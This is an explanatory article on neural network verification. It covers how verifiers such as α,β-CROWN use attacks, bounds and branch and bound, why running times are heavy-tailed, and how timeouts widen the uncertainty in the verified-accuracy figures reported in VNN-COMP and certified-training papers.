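# Heavy-tailed running times and timeouts in neural network verification benchmarks

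## What is a verification query, and what does it mean for one to time out?

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a neural network behaves as required on every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and either proves the property, finds an input that breaks it, or gives no answer. An early target was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft with a prototype built from small neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that they always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

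Verifiers finish many such proofs within seconds. On other properties, sometimes of the same network, they run for hours or days, and researchers stop them before they reach an answer. The pattern resembles what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning roughly that extreme values occur far more often than a bell curve would predict. This matters because published figures for a network's robustness depend partly on how long researchers let the verifier run.

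### Networks, properties and queries

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most widely studied activation function in verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. If we fix whether each neuron is on (positive input) or off (negative input), the network only adds and multiplies by constants, which linear programming software handles well. Verification is difficult because different inputs switch on different neurons.

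The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. Take an image $x$ that the network correctly assigns to class $y$, and let $f_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The network is robust at $x$ within a distance $\epsilon$ if

$$f_y(x') - f_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq y \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

This means that altering each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ cannot change the label. The margin is the smallest of these differences in score, and the task is to show that it is above zero. There are too many possible images to try them all. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and with $\epsilon = 2/255$ each can take up to five values, which gives up to $5^{3072}$ images.

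A query (many papers write "instance") is one network, one property and one time limit. It can end in three ways:

- The verifier proves the property. Result tables often list this as "unsat", because the query formally asks whether a counterexample exists, and none does.
- The verifier finds a counterexample, an allowed input on which the property fails. Tables list this as "sat".
- The verifier gives no answer, and the result is "unknown".

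Much of the public data on these outcomes comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020. The organisers run every team's verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 queries in the main track, grouped into 24 benchmarks, or sets of related queries.

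### The stages of a verifier

Modern verifiers try fast methods before slow ones, usually an attack, then a quick bound, then a search. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the top four tools in the 2022 competition all had a fast path for easy queries, a way of bounding many neuron values at once, and a way of splitting hard queries into cases.

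The attack looks for a counterexample directly. A common method is projected gradient descent, which starts at a point in the allowed region, finds the small change to the input that shrinks the margin fastest, and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves the region, the method moves the point back inside, and it repeats the process a set number of times. If the margin drops below zero, the query is over, since anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on that input. A failed attack doesn't show that no counterexample exists. One VNN-COMP benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from this sort of attack. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that Ladner and colleagues include as a baseline, found none of them in 2026, while α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition, found 45.

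The verifier next computes a quick lower bound on the margin. It first works out the range of each neuron's input over the allowed region. Some neurons are always on or always off in that region, so they behave linearly. A neuron whose input can be positive or negative there is called unstable, and these neurons make the query hard. The verifier replaces each unstable neuron's bent ReLU curve with an area between straight lines that encloses it, then carries the lines through the network to get the bound. The bound is valid because these areas include everything the network can do, but they also include things it cannot do, so the bound may be below zero even when the true margin is comfortably positive. In that case the query is still open.

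Both stages end quickly because the user fixes the number of attack steps and bounding passes in advance. SuperSimple consists of only these two stages, so its results show how long they take and how much they achieve. On the ACAS Xu queries that it solved in 2026, using a machine without a graphics processor, it found counterexamples in roughly 0.2 to 6 seconds and completed proofs in about 6.5 or 9.6 seconds. Over the main track, it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. More than half of SuperSimple's 1,551 came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only one hidden layer of 128 neurons. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses much larger image classifiers, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

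### Branch and bound

What remains goes to branch and bound. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, describe it as follows. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two cases, one in which the neuron is on and one in which it is off. Each case has one bend fewer to approximate, so its bound tends to be tighter. If the bound in a case proves the property there, the case is closed. If a counterexample appears in any case, the whole query is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks another unstable neuron and splits again. (Some verifiers cut up the range of inputs instead, which suits networks with few inputs.)

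Duong and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$x_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1), \quad x_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad x_5 = -x_3 + x_4 - 1.$$

The property to prove is $x_5 \le 0$. The input to $x_3$ ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 and the input to $x_4$ from −4 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. Combining the largest possible $x_4$, which is 2, with the smallest possible $x_3$, which is 0, gives a quick bound of $x_5 \le 1$. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because no single input produces both extremes. $x_4$ reaches 2 only at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, where $x_3$ is 1.5. The verifier therefore splits on $x_4$.

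| Case | Upper bound on $x_5$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 1 | Too loose; split on $x_4$ |
| $x_4$ off | −1 | Closed |
| $x_4$ on | 0.5 | Still too loose, but $x_3$ must now be on as well |
| $x_4$ on, $x_3$ on | −0.5 | Exact; closed |

In the third row, $x_4$ is on, so $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1. This happens to make the input to $x_3$ at least 0.5, so $x_3$ is no longer unstable and doesn't need a split. With both neurons fixed, the output is $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 3$, and its largest value is −0.5, so the single split on $x_4$ is enough.

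Without that luck, and if the bound had stayed too loose on both sides, a second level of splits would have produced four cases. A third unstable neuron could have made it eight. Each further level can double the number of cases, so a full tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ cases, which is 1,024 at ten levels and more than a billion at thirty. The tree can't be deeper than the number of unstable neurons, and once the search has fixed all of them, a linear program decides the case exactly. Branch and bound is therefore a complete verifier for ReLU networks, meaning it would settle every query given unlimited time and memory, while SuperSimple is incomplete.

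The guarantee that the search will eventually finish is useless for planning. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so the search could face $2^{300}$ cases, which is more than $10^{90}$. Real searches usually examine far fewer, since many cases close early and fixing one neuron often fixes others. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs. But the user cannot simply read off from the network and the property how many cases a given query will need, and Kaulen and colleagues write that nobody knows what makes some queries harder than others. On a 2026 benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, for example, α,β-CROWN proved query 10 in 6.67 seconds and query 14 in 481 seconds, and no tool in the competition answered query 9.

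Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially on the worst queries. We can't infer from this how often long runs occur on the queries people actually pose.

### Timeouts and what they leave unknown

Every query has a time limit because the search may take longer than anyone will wait. A timeout is a query on which the verifier reaches that limit without an answer. A query can also end in "unknown" for other reasons. A program can crash, and SuperSimple stops after its second stage even if it has no answer, so a longer limit would not help it. A complete verifier that times out would eventually find the answer if it kept running, but we don't know how long that would take.

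When a query times out, its running time is known only to exceed the time limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as they do the lifespan of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. In preparing the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of them timed out. Some of those might have needed 1,001 seconds and others several centuries, but the data don't show which. Counting each of them as 1,000 seconds makes the average running time too low by an unknown amount, and leaving them out makes it lower still.

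Whether a query times out depends as much on the tool and the machine as on the network. Verifiers originally took from seconds to days on the ACAS Xu queries, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

People who run verifiers usually want to assess a network as a whole, so they pose one robustness query for each image in a test set and report the verified accuracy, also called certified accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust within the time limit. One of the CIFAR-10 networks behind the same benchmark classifies 83.54% of its test images correctly and has a verified accuracy of 66.04% at $\epsilon = 2/255$. The gap between the two figures includes images with a known counterexample and 658 images, out of 10,000, on which α,β-CROWN timed out.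 The network may well be robust on some of those 658, but verified accuracy counts them all as failures, so it is a lower bound on the accuracy that an unlimited search would establish.

The standard way to compare tools is a cactus plot, which sorts each tool's solved queries from fastest to slowest and plots the running count against time. The curve shows how many queries the tool solved within each amount of time. On an easy benchmark it nearly reaches its full height within seconds, while on a hard one it keeps rising slowly until the time limit. On Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, so its curve ends at 38. The other 22 have no running time to plot and appear only as the gap between the end of the curve and 60.

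## How are running times spread in published benchmarks?

In large verification experiments, verifiers spend most of their computing time on queries they never solve. The most useful totals come from Kaulen and colleagues, who ran three branch-and-bound verifiers (α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval) on eleven benchmarks with a time limit of 600 seconds per query. VeriNet couldn't handle one of the benchmarks and Oval couldn't handle five, which leaves 27 pairs of verifier and benchmark. For each pair, they report how many queries the verifier solved and how many GPU hours it used.

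### Splitting the total between solved and unsolved queries

The published totals lump solved and unsolved queries together. We can separate them if we assume that every unsolved query ran for the full 600 seconds. Take the benchmark called Marabou, a set of robustness queries on a small CIFAR-10 network. (There is also a verifier of that name.) α,β-CROWN solved 193 of the 500 queries and used 51.73 GPU hours. The other 307 queries would have used

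$$307 \times 600 \text{ s} = 184{,}200 \text{ s} \approx 51.17 \text{ hours},$$

or 98.9% of the total. That leaves 0.56 hours, about 2,030 seconds, for the 193 solved queries, an average of 10.5 seconds each.

The table repeats this for α,β-CROWN on all eleven benchmarks. The first four use networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. "5 100" and "8 100" are fully connected, and the two "Conv" networks are convolutional. ViT is a vision transformer, which classifies images using a different architecture from the others.

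| Benchmark | Solved | GPU hours in total | Unsolved queries × 600 s, in hours | Share of total | Average per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 100 | 868 of 960 | 31.44 | 15.33 | 49% | 67 s |
| 8 100 | 767 of 947 | 41.32 | 30.00 | 73% | 53 s |
| Conv Big | 918 of 929 | 1.50 | 1.83 | over 100% | – |
| Conv Small | 979 of 980 | 1.26 | 0.17 | 13% | 4 s |
| ResNet 2B | 619 of 703 | 15.16 | 14.00 | 92% | 7 s |
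| Marabou | 193 of 500 | 51.73 | 51.17 | 99% | 11 s |
| Oval21 | 210 of 500 | 50.47 | 48.33 | 96% | 37 s |
| ViT | 251 of 500 | 41.86 | 41.50 | 99% | 5 s |
| SRI ResNet A | 198 of 500 | 51.74 | 50.33 | 97% | 26 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 361 of 500 | 24.73 | 23.17 | 94% | 16 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 421 of 500 | 14.63 | 13.17 | 90% | 13 s |

Excluding Conv Big, where the arithmetic fails, unsolved queries make up 26% of all queries and about 89% of the computing time. On Marabou, unsolved queries also account for most of the other two verifiers' computing time, with 54.0 of 54.28 hours for VeriNet and 52.2 of 53.32 hours for Oval.

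On the networks 5 100 and 8 100, by contrast, α,β-CROWN averaged almost a minute or more per solved query. On these two benchmarks it spends up to the first 240 seconds of a query on mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that represents each unstable neuron with a 0-or-1 variable. VeriNet averaged only 21 seconds per solved query on 5 100, but it solved 580 queries there, compared with α,β-CROWN's 868. A stronger verifier can have a longer average because the extra queries it solves tend to be hard.

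The share of unsolved queries also depends on how the researchers chose the queries. For the two fully connected networks, the two Conv networks and ResNet 2B, Kaulen and colleagues used every correctly classified image among the first 1,000 in the test set, and α,β-CROWN left between 0.1% and 19% of queries unsolved. For the other six networks, they followed the competition's selection rules and, where a benchmark offered several networks, used the one with the most timeouts. The unsolved share for these six was between 16% and 61%, which reflects hard cases rather than typical networks.

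On ViT, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the selection rules also exclude any query that an attack or a quick bound can settle. The fast group remains even then, with α,β-CROWN averaging between 5 and 16 seconds on the queries it solved. Some of those fast answers must come from a short search, or from a quick bound tighter than the one used for screening.

### How far the assumption holds

On Conv Big, α,β-CROWN left 11 queries unsolved. If each had run to the 600-second limit, they would have taken 1.83 hours in total, but the whole benchmark took only 1.50 hours. Even if the 918 solved queries had taken no time, the unsolved ones could have averaged at most 491 seconds. At least some must have stopped before the limit, perhaps because the program crashed or ran out of memory.

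None of the other 26 pairs contradicts the assumption in this way, but that is weak evidence that it holds for them. The average time per solved query is calculated from the small difference between two large numbers, so small errors can change it a lot. If three of the 307 unsolved Marabou queries had crashed at the start, the average would rise from 10.5 to about 20 seconds. If each timeout had overrun the limit by three seconds, it would fall to about 6 seconds. The share of time spent on unsolved queries would barely change in either case, so I trust that figure much more than the averages.

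Kaulen and colleagues mention that the verifiers solved only 11 to 15 queries in the Marabou benchmark after the first 10 seconds, and that they solved most of the rest very quickly or not at all. α,β-CROWN therefore solved at least 178 queries in the first 10 seconds and at most 15 more, or 3% of the benchmark, in the remaining 590 seconds.

Their experiment in stopping hopeless queries early provides a further check. It uses a classifier to decide every 10 seconds whether to stop each query. At the setting they tabulate that stops queries most readily, α,β-CROWN still solved 188 of the Marabou queries, using 1.07 GPU hours in total. The 312 unsolved queries should have used at least 10 seconds each, so the 188 solved ones averaged no more than 4 seconds. Five more queries were solved without early stopping but not at this setting, and they must have been much slower. On the original assumption,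 they averaged more than four minutes each and took over 60% of the time spent on all 193 solved queries.

An average therefore summarizes these running times poorly. On Marabou, α,β-CROWN's average over solved queries is about 10 seconds, but its median over all queries is above 600 seconds because it left more than half unsolved. On ViT, it solved 251 of 500 queries, so the median falls on the slowest queries it solved.

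### Running times query by query

To see how running times are spread between the fast answers and the timeouts, we need the time for each query, not just totals. Competition reports such as *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) list each tool's running time on each query. One benchmark in that report, Cifar Bias Field, tests whether a CIFAR-10 classifier keeps its label when brightness varies smoothly across the image. It has 72 queries with a limit of 300 seconds each. All of them use the same classifier with an extra layer in front, so differences in network size can't explain differences in running time.

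VeriNet solved 70 of the 72. Its median time over all 72 queries was 4.8 seconds, its 90th percentile was 53.1 seconds, and its longest successful run took 109 seconds. Grouping the queries by running time gives:

| VeriNet's running time | Queries | Combined time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 s | 39 | 165 s |
| 5 to 10 s | 17 | 106 s |
| 10 to 30 s | 7 | 111 s |
| 30 to 110 s | 7 | 477 s |
| No answer | 2 | up to 600 s |

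The six slowest solved queries took slightly more time than the other 64 combined. If the two unsolved queries ran to the time limit, they used 41% of the total time. On this benchmark, 14 queries took between 10 and 110 seconds, so the gap in mid-range running times on Marabou is not a general feature of verification.

VeriNet never finished in less than 3.78 seconds, which suggests that every running time includes a fixed overhead, such as the time to load the network. The organisers subtract a start-up time measured on tiny networks, but a large network probably takes longer to load. Fixed overhead can make the spread look narrower than it is. If the overhead is about 3.8 seconds, the median query needed only about one second of actual work and the longest solved query about 105, a ratio of about 100 rather than the 23 given by the published times.

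CGDTest, another entrant, looks for counterexamples by gradient descent and does no branch and bound. It took between 3.08 and 3.69 seconds on 71 of the 72 queries. The queries therefore take about the same time to load and attack, and the spread in VeriNet's times comes from proving the property. CGDTest's answers are unreliable, and the organisers found that it often reported that a property held when other tools had counterexamples.

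These times come from a single run of a tool on each query, so they measure the spread across queries, but not how much the time would vary if the tool reran the same query with different random choices.

### Where the long runs occur

Challenging Certified Training used a larger set of 60,000 queries. Only 5% of them (2,994) timed out, but at 1,000 seconds each these timeouts took roughly 830 hours. The failure rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network.

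Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposer chose the 60 queries that entered the competition. The proposer sorted the original queries by α,β-CROWN's running time and drew from four groups: 12 queries from those under 10 seconds, 12 from those between 10 and 100 seconds, 18 from those between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and 18 from the timeouts. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original queries. A cactus plot for this benchmark compares tools on hard queries and doesn't show the distribution of running times for an ordinary test set.

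Long runs are also concentrated in certain benchmarks. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left 209 of 3,373 queries unsolved, or 6%. It solved every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and 190 of the 209 failures came from five image classification benchmarks: the vision transformer, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, Challenging Certified Training, and one from the team behind the CORA verifier. The safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 queries, nearly a third of the track, and α,β-CROWN solved them all with a limit of 20 seconds. If we pool all the queries into one curve, its shape depends heavily on how many each proposer submitted.

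Running time on a query also depends on the tool. In the 2022 results for Cifar Bias Field, VeriNet took 5.1 seconds on query 9 and α,β-CROWN took 6.1, while MN-BaB, which finished second overall that year, took 151. MN-BaB gave no answer on query 1, which VeriNet proved in 5.5 seconds. But some queries seem hard for more than one tool. Query 62 took VeriNet 109 seconds and α,β-CROWN 257.

The 2026 ACAS Xu results show that the spread of running times can depend on the tool. On the first 45 queries, all about properties that hold, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds. The verifier nnenum also proved all 45, but took between 1 and 78 seconds. The two ran on different machines (PyRAT's had a graphics processor and nnenum's didn't), so this isn't a clean comparison of algorithms. But a faster machine alone would shrink all of nnenum's times by a similar factor, so it would not reduce the 78-fold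 range to PyRAT's range of less than threefold.

On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 queries, while ACT, which placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. Some of ACT's answers may be wrong, since the competition doesn't require proofs that others can check, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. But no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties. If ACT's answers are right, the 77 queries that α,β-CROWN left unsolved were hard for that tool at that time limit, but another method could solve them.

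These results fit an earlier comparison of verifiers, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024). Kaulen and colleagues cite it for the observation that running time can vary drastically with both the query and the algorithm, as it does in other NP-complete problems. Any distribution of verification times is therefore specific to the verifier, the machine and the chosen set of queries.

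### Missing answers that are not timeouts

Other failures are easy to mistake for timeouts in competition results. A timeout, a crash and an "unknown" all score zero points, and the tables of running times have a dash wherever a tool has no valid answer. The difference can matter even for a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN, since at least some of its unsolved queries on Conv Big ended before the time limit.

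In a statistical analysis of running times, an unsolved query counts as censored at 600 seconds only if the verifier was still working on it then. If the verifier crashed after five seconds, we know only that it hadn't found an answer by that point, and recording the run as 600 seconds makes the tail look heavier than the data support.

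## How much can a timeout change a network's reported verified accuracy?

Timeouts can change verified accuracy by at most the share of test images that timed out, because each timeout affects only one image. In published results for image classifiers, the share of images without an answer ranges from one in 10,000 to apparently almost the whole test set.

### Bounds on the true robust accuracy

Suppose a verifier gets one robustness query per image in a test set, each with time limit $T$. Let $A(T)$ be the verified accuracy, $u(T)$ the share of images on which the verifier times out, and $c(T)$ the share with a known counterexample. Misclassified images count toward $c(T)$ because the unaltered image is itself a counterexample. The three shares add up to 1.

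Let $R$ be the true robust accuracy, the share of images that an unlimited search would prove robust. Every proven image counts towards $R$, no image with a counterexample does, and a timeout could go either way. Therefore

$$A(T) \le R \le A(T) + u(T).$$

A verifier that finds a proof or counterexample within 100 seconds also finds it when the limit is 1,000 seconds, so neither $A(T)$ nor $c(T)$ can fall as $T$ grows. The upper bound, $1 - c(T)$, therefore can't rise, and a longer limit can only narrow the interval. How quickly it narrows depends on the tail of the running times.

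This reasoning depends on three conditions. The verifier's answers must be correct. The longer run must continue the shorter one, which may not happen if the tool divides its time limit between several methods or makes random choices. And $u(T)$ must include crashes and other missing answers as well as timeouts, or the upper bound will be too low.

Researchers can report the result in three ways. They usually count timeouts as not verified and report $A(T)$ alone. They can also report both ends of the interval, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) did in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Or they can leave timeouts out and divide the number of proven images by the number of answered ones, which gives $A(T)/(1-u(T))$.

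### Six networks under the three conventions

The six networks behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark show how much the choice matters. Ladner and colleagues list results for each on 10,000 test images, at the 1,000-second limit. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, with a standard and a wider version for each dataset and value of $\epsilon$. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

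| Network | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper bound | Timeouts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% | 70.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% | 35.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% | 35.06% |
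| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% | 28.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% | 29.53% |

The calculation assumes that the published verified accuracy counts timeouts as failures. Ladner and colleagues don't state this, but we can check whether it is consistent with the figures. Under this assumption, subtracting verified accuracy and timeouts from standard accuracy gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that have a counterexample. This share is 10.92% for the first network and 10.76% for the wide version. The shares would be 17.50% and 25.09% if the published figures counted timeouts as verified, and about 15% and 19% if they left timeouts out.

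In *CTBENCH*, an independent benchmark, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CNN-7 with the same method, MTL-IBP, and attacks broke 11.13% of its test images at the same $\epsilon$. Their network isn't identical, but only the first reading gives a similar number, so that reading is almost certainly right.

At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's verified accuracy is 5.76 percentage points higher than the wide network's, but the bounds don't establish which network is more robust. The standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's between 60.28% and 74.61%. The true difference could therefore be anything from 12.34 points in favour of the standard network to 8.57 points in favour of the wide one.

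To see what would reverse the ranking, suppose that the same share $q$ of timeouts is robust in both networks. The wide network then wins if

$$60.28 + 14.33q > 66.04 + 6.58q,$$

which means $q$ must be above $5.76/7.75$, or about 0.74. The wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, so it gains more from each increase in $q$.

Leaving timeouts out shrinks the gap from 5.76 points to 0.33. This assumes that timed-out queries are robust as often as answered ones, about 70% of the time. But the answered queries include all the misclassified images, which can't be robust and don't time out. It makes more sense to compare timeouts with the answered queries on correctly classified images, of which 85.8% were robust for the standard network and 84.9% for the wide one. Applying those rates to the timeouts gives estimates of 71.69% and 72.44%, so this small change in method reverses the ranking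 and puts the wide network ahead by 0.75 points.

I wouldn't trust either estimate enough to choose between the networks, because timeouts aren't a random sample of queries. The verifier's opening attack finds many of the counterexamples, which suggests that the remaining images are robust more often than average. But images with a large margin are easy to prove robust, so the timeouts probably include many images whose margin is close to zero, whether positive or negative. The slowest answered queries most resemble the timeouts, so they would be a better guide than all the answered queries. For instance, if over 80% of the queries answered between 100 and 1,000 seconds were robust, that would be some evidence for the wide network.

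Timeouts have a smaller effect on the other two pairs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the intervals overlap only between 35.49% and 35.92%. The wide network could be better only if at least two thirds of its timeouts were robust and few or none of the standard network's were. If the same share of timeouts is robust in both networks, the standard network stays ahead by almost 0.9 points, because the two have nearly the same number of timeouts.

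On Tiny ImageNet, the wide network leads by 0.54 points in verified accuracy and also has more timeouts, so it stays ahead for any value of $q$ shared by both networks. The standard network could catch up only if at least 23% of its timeouts were robust, and it would take more if any of the wide network's were robust too. In both pairs, the same network leads under all three conventions, although the intervals overlap.

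### Leaving timeouts out of a study of circuits

A recent example of the third convention comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a region. The method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs.

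One set of experiments on circuits reportedly allows each query 45 seconds of branch and bound and leaves timeouts out of the results, with timeout rates between 1% and 8.6%. The success rates represent all the circuits only if the ones that timed out are robust about as often as the others.

Whether it is defensible to leave timeouts out of a success rate depends on the size of the difference being reported. If a share $u$ of all queries times out and a share $r$ of the answered queries succeeds, the success rate over all queries lies between $r(1-u)$ and $r(1-u)+u$. With 8.6% timeouts and a 50% success rate on answered queries, the range is 45.7% to 54.3%. If two methods for finding circuits both have 8.6% timeouts, a gap of more than 9.4 percentage points between their success rates on answered queries would not reverse, even if every timeout of the weaker method were a success and every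 timeout of the stronger one a failure.

Hadad and colleagues claim that their circuits are substantially more robust than those found by checking a sample of inputs. Leaving out the few percent of queries that time out can't reverse a difference that large. But leaving out timeouts would be a poor choice for the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, where it produces a gap of 0.33 points between networks with timeout rates of 6.58% and 14.33%.

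A high success rate across circuits does not provide a proof for a circuit whose query timed out. Timeouts also affect the search for a circuit. The basic algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the remaining circuit still passes the check. If the check times out, the safe choice is to keep the component, even though the timeout is not evidence that the component is essential. The resulting circuit may therefore be larger than necessary.

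### Time limits in certified-training papers

Verified accuracy is the main measure of success in certified training, which trains networks to be robust in a way that verifiers can easily prove. Many certified training methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a simple range of possible values through each layer. Training then favors good bounds as well as correct answers. MTL-IBP, which produced the six networks above, combines IBP with a penalty for mistakes on attacked images.

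A limit of 1,000 seconds per image is common in this field. Mao and colleagues use it with the verifier MN-BaB. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses it with α,β-CROWN for its main experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, used the Oval verifier, with the same limit according to Kaulen and colleagues.

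How much of the search a verifier completes before a timeout depends on the hardware and the network. Kaulen and colleagues give each experiment one Nvidia H100 graphics processor and 14 processor cores, and a slower machine would examine fewer cases in the same time. They let α,β-CROWN process up to 1,024 cases at once for the standard CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, but only 512 for the wide version, because the hardware couldn't hold more in memory. Each case also takes more computation on the wide network, which slows the search further.

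They also shorten the limit to 300 seconds for MNIST and for their comparison of network architectures. They warn that the shorter limit may favour smaller models in the comparison, and that wider networks might do better with more time. This worry is reasonable, because the wide network had a timeout rate of 14.33% at 2/255 even with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

Mao and colleagues complain that papers often copy earlier results for comparison, although the verifier and computing budget were different. Their own benchmark uses one verifier and one limit throughout. It also lists adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that their attacks failed to break. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so in effect they publish both bounds. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$:

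| Training method | Standard accuracy | Lower bound (verified) | Upper bound (attacks) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 |
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 |

SABR applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole allowed region. PGD training uses attacked images without any bounds, so it does nothing to make proofs easier.

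The SABR and MTL-IBP networks are both more robust than the plain IBP network, since their lower bounds are above its upper bound. But MTL-IBP's lead of 0.80 points over SABR is smaller than the gap between the lower and upper bounds for either method, so the SABR network could be more robust than the MTL-IBP network.

The PGD network has a verified accuracy of about zero, yet it may be the most robust network in the table. Mao and colleagues explain that the verifier proved none of the first 10 images within the limit, and they evidently extended this result to the whole test set. Ten images are a small sample, since a verifier that could prove a quarter of all images within the limit would still fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. Still, the figure for the whole test set is unlikely to be close to the MTL-IBP network's 64.41%.

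The contrast is even larger on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The IBP network's robust accuracy is between 98.26% and 98.27%, a difference of one image in 10,000, while the PGD network's is between about 0% and 98.97%. A time limit therefore has almost no effect on the IBP network's verified accuracy, but it could account for nearly all of the images left unverified for the PGD network.

### What happens when the limit changes

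Kaulen and colleagues compare timeouts of 100, 250 and 1,000 seconds. They train many versions of a network and look for those with the best trade-offs between standard and verified accuracy, known as the Pareto front. A version is on the front if no other version is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They find that 100 seconds is enough to identify most of the networks on the 1,000-second front for CIFAR-10, but Tiny ImageNet needs 250 seconds. Longer timeouts raise verified accuracy but usually don't change the front much.

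They plot the accuracies at each limit without tabulating them, but their computing times allow a rough check. A query uses one second of computing time for each second that it remains unanswered. The average time per query with limit $T$ is therefore the area under the curve of unanswered queries up to that point:

$$\text{average time} = \int_0^T u(s)\,ds.$$

Verifying ten MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 involved 100,000 queries. These took 1,311 hours in total with a 1,000-second limit and 208 hours with a 100-second limit, or an average of 47.2 and 7.5 seconds per query. The extra 39.7 seconds per query accumulated over the 900 seconds between the limits, so on average $39.7/900$, or 4.4%, of queries were unanswered during that time. Since the unanswered fraction $u(T)$ can't rise as $T$ increases, it was at least 4.4% at 100 seconds and at most 4.4% at 1,000 seconds.

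Each query still unanswered at 100 seconds had used 100 seconds, so an average of 7.5 seconds per query means that at most 7.5% were unanswered at that point. Extending the limit therefore raised these networks' verified accuracy by at most 7.5 percentage points on average, and probably by much less. For eleven SABR networks, the same calculation gives at least 4.9% and at most 7.4% unanswered at 100 seconds. Crashes would make these figures wrong, as they would the earlier estimates from total computing time.

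The shorter limit cut computing time by a factor of 6.3 for MTL-IBP and 7.0 for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but the hours they report for these two methods don't support that.

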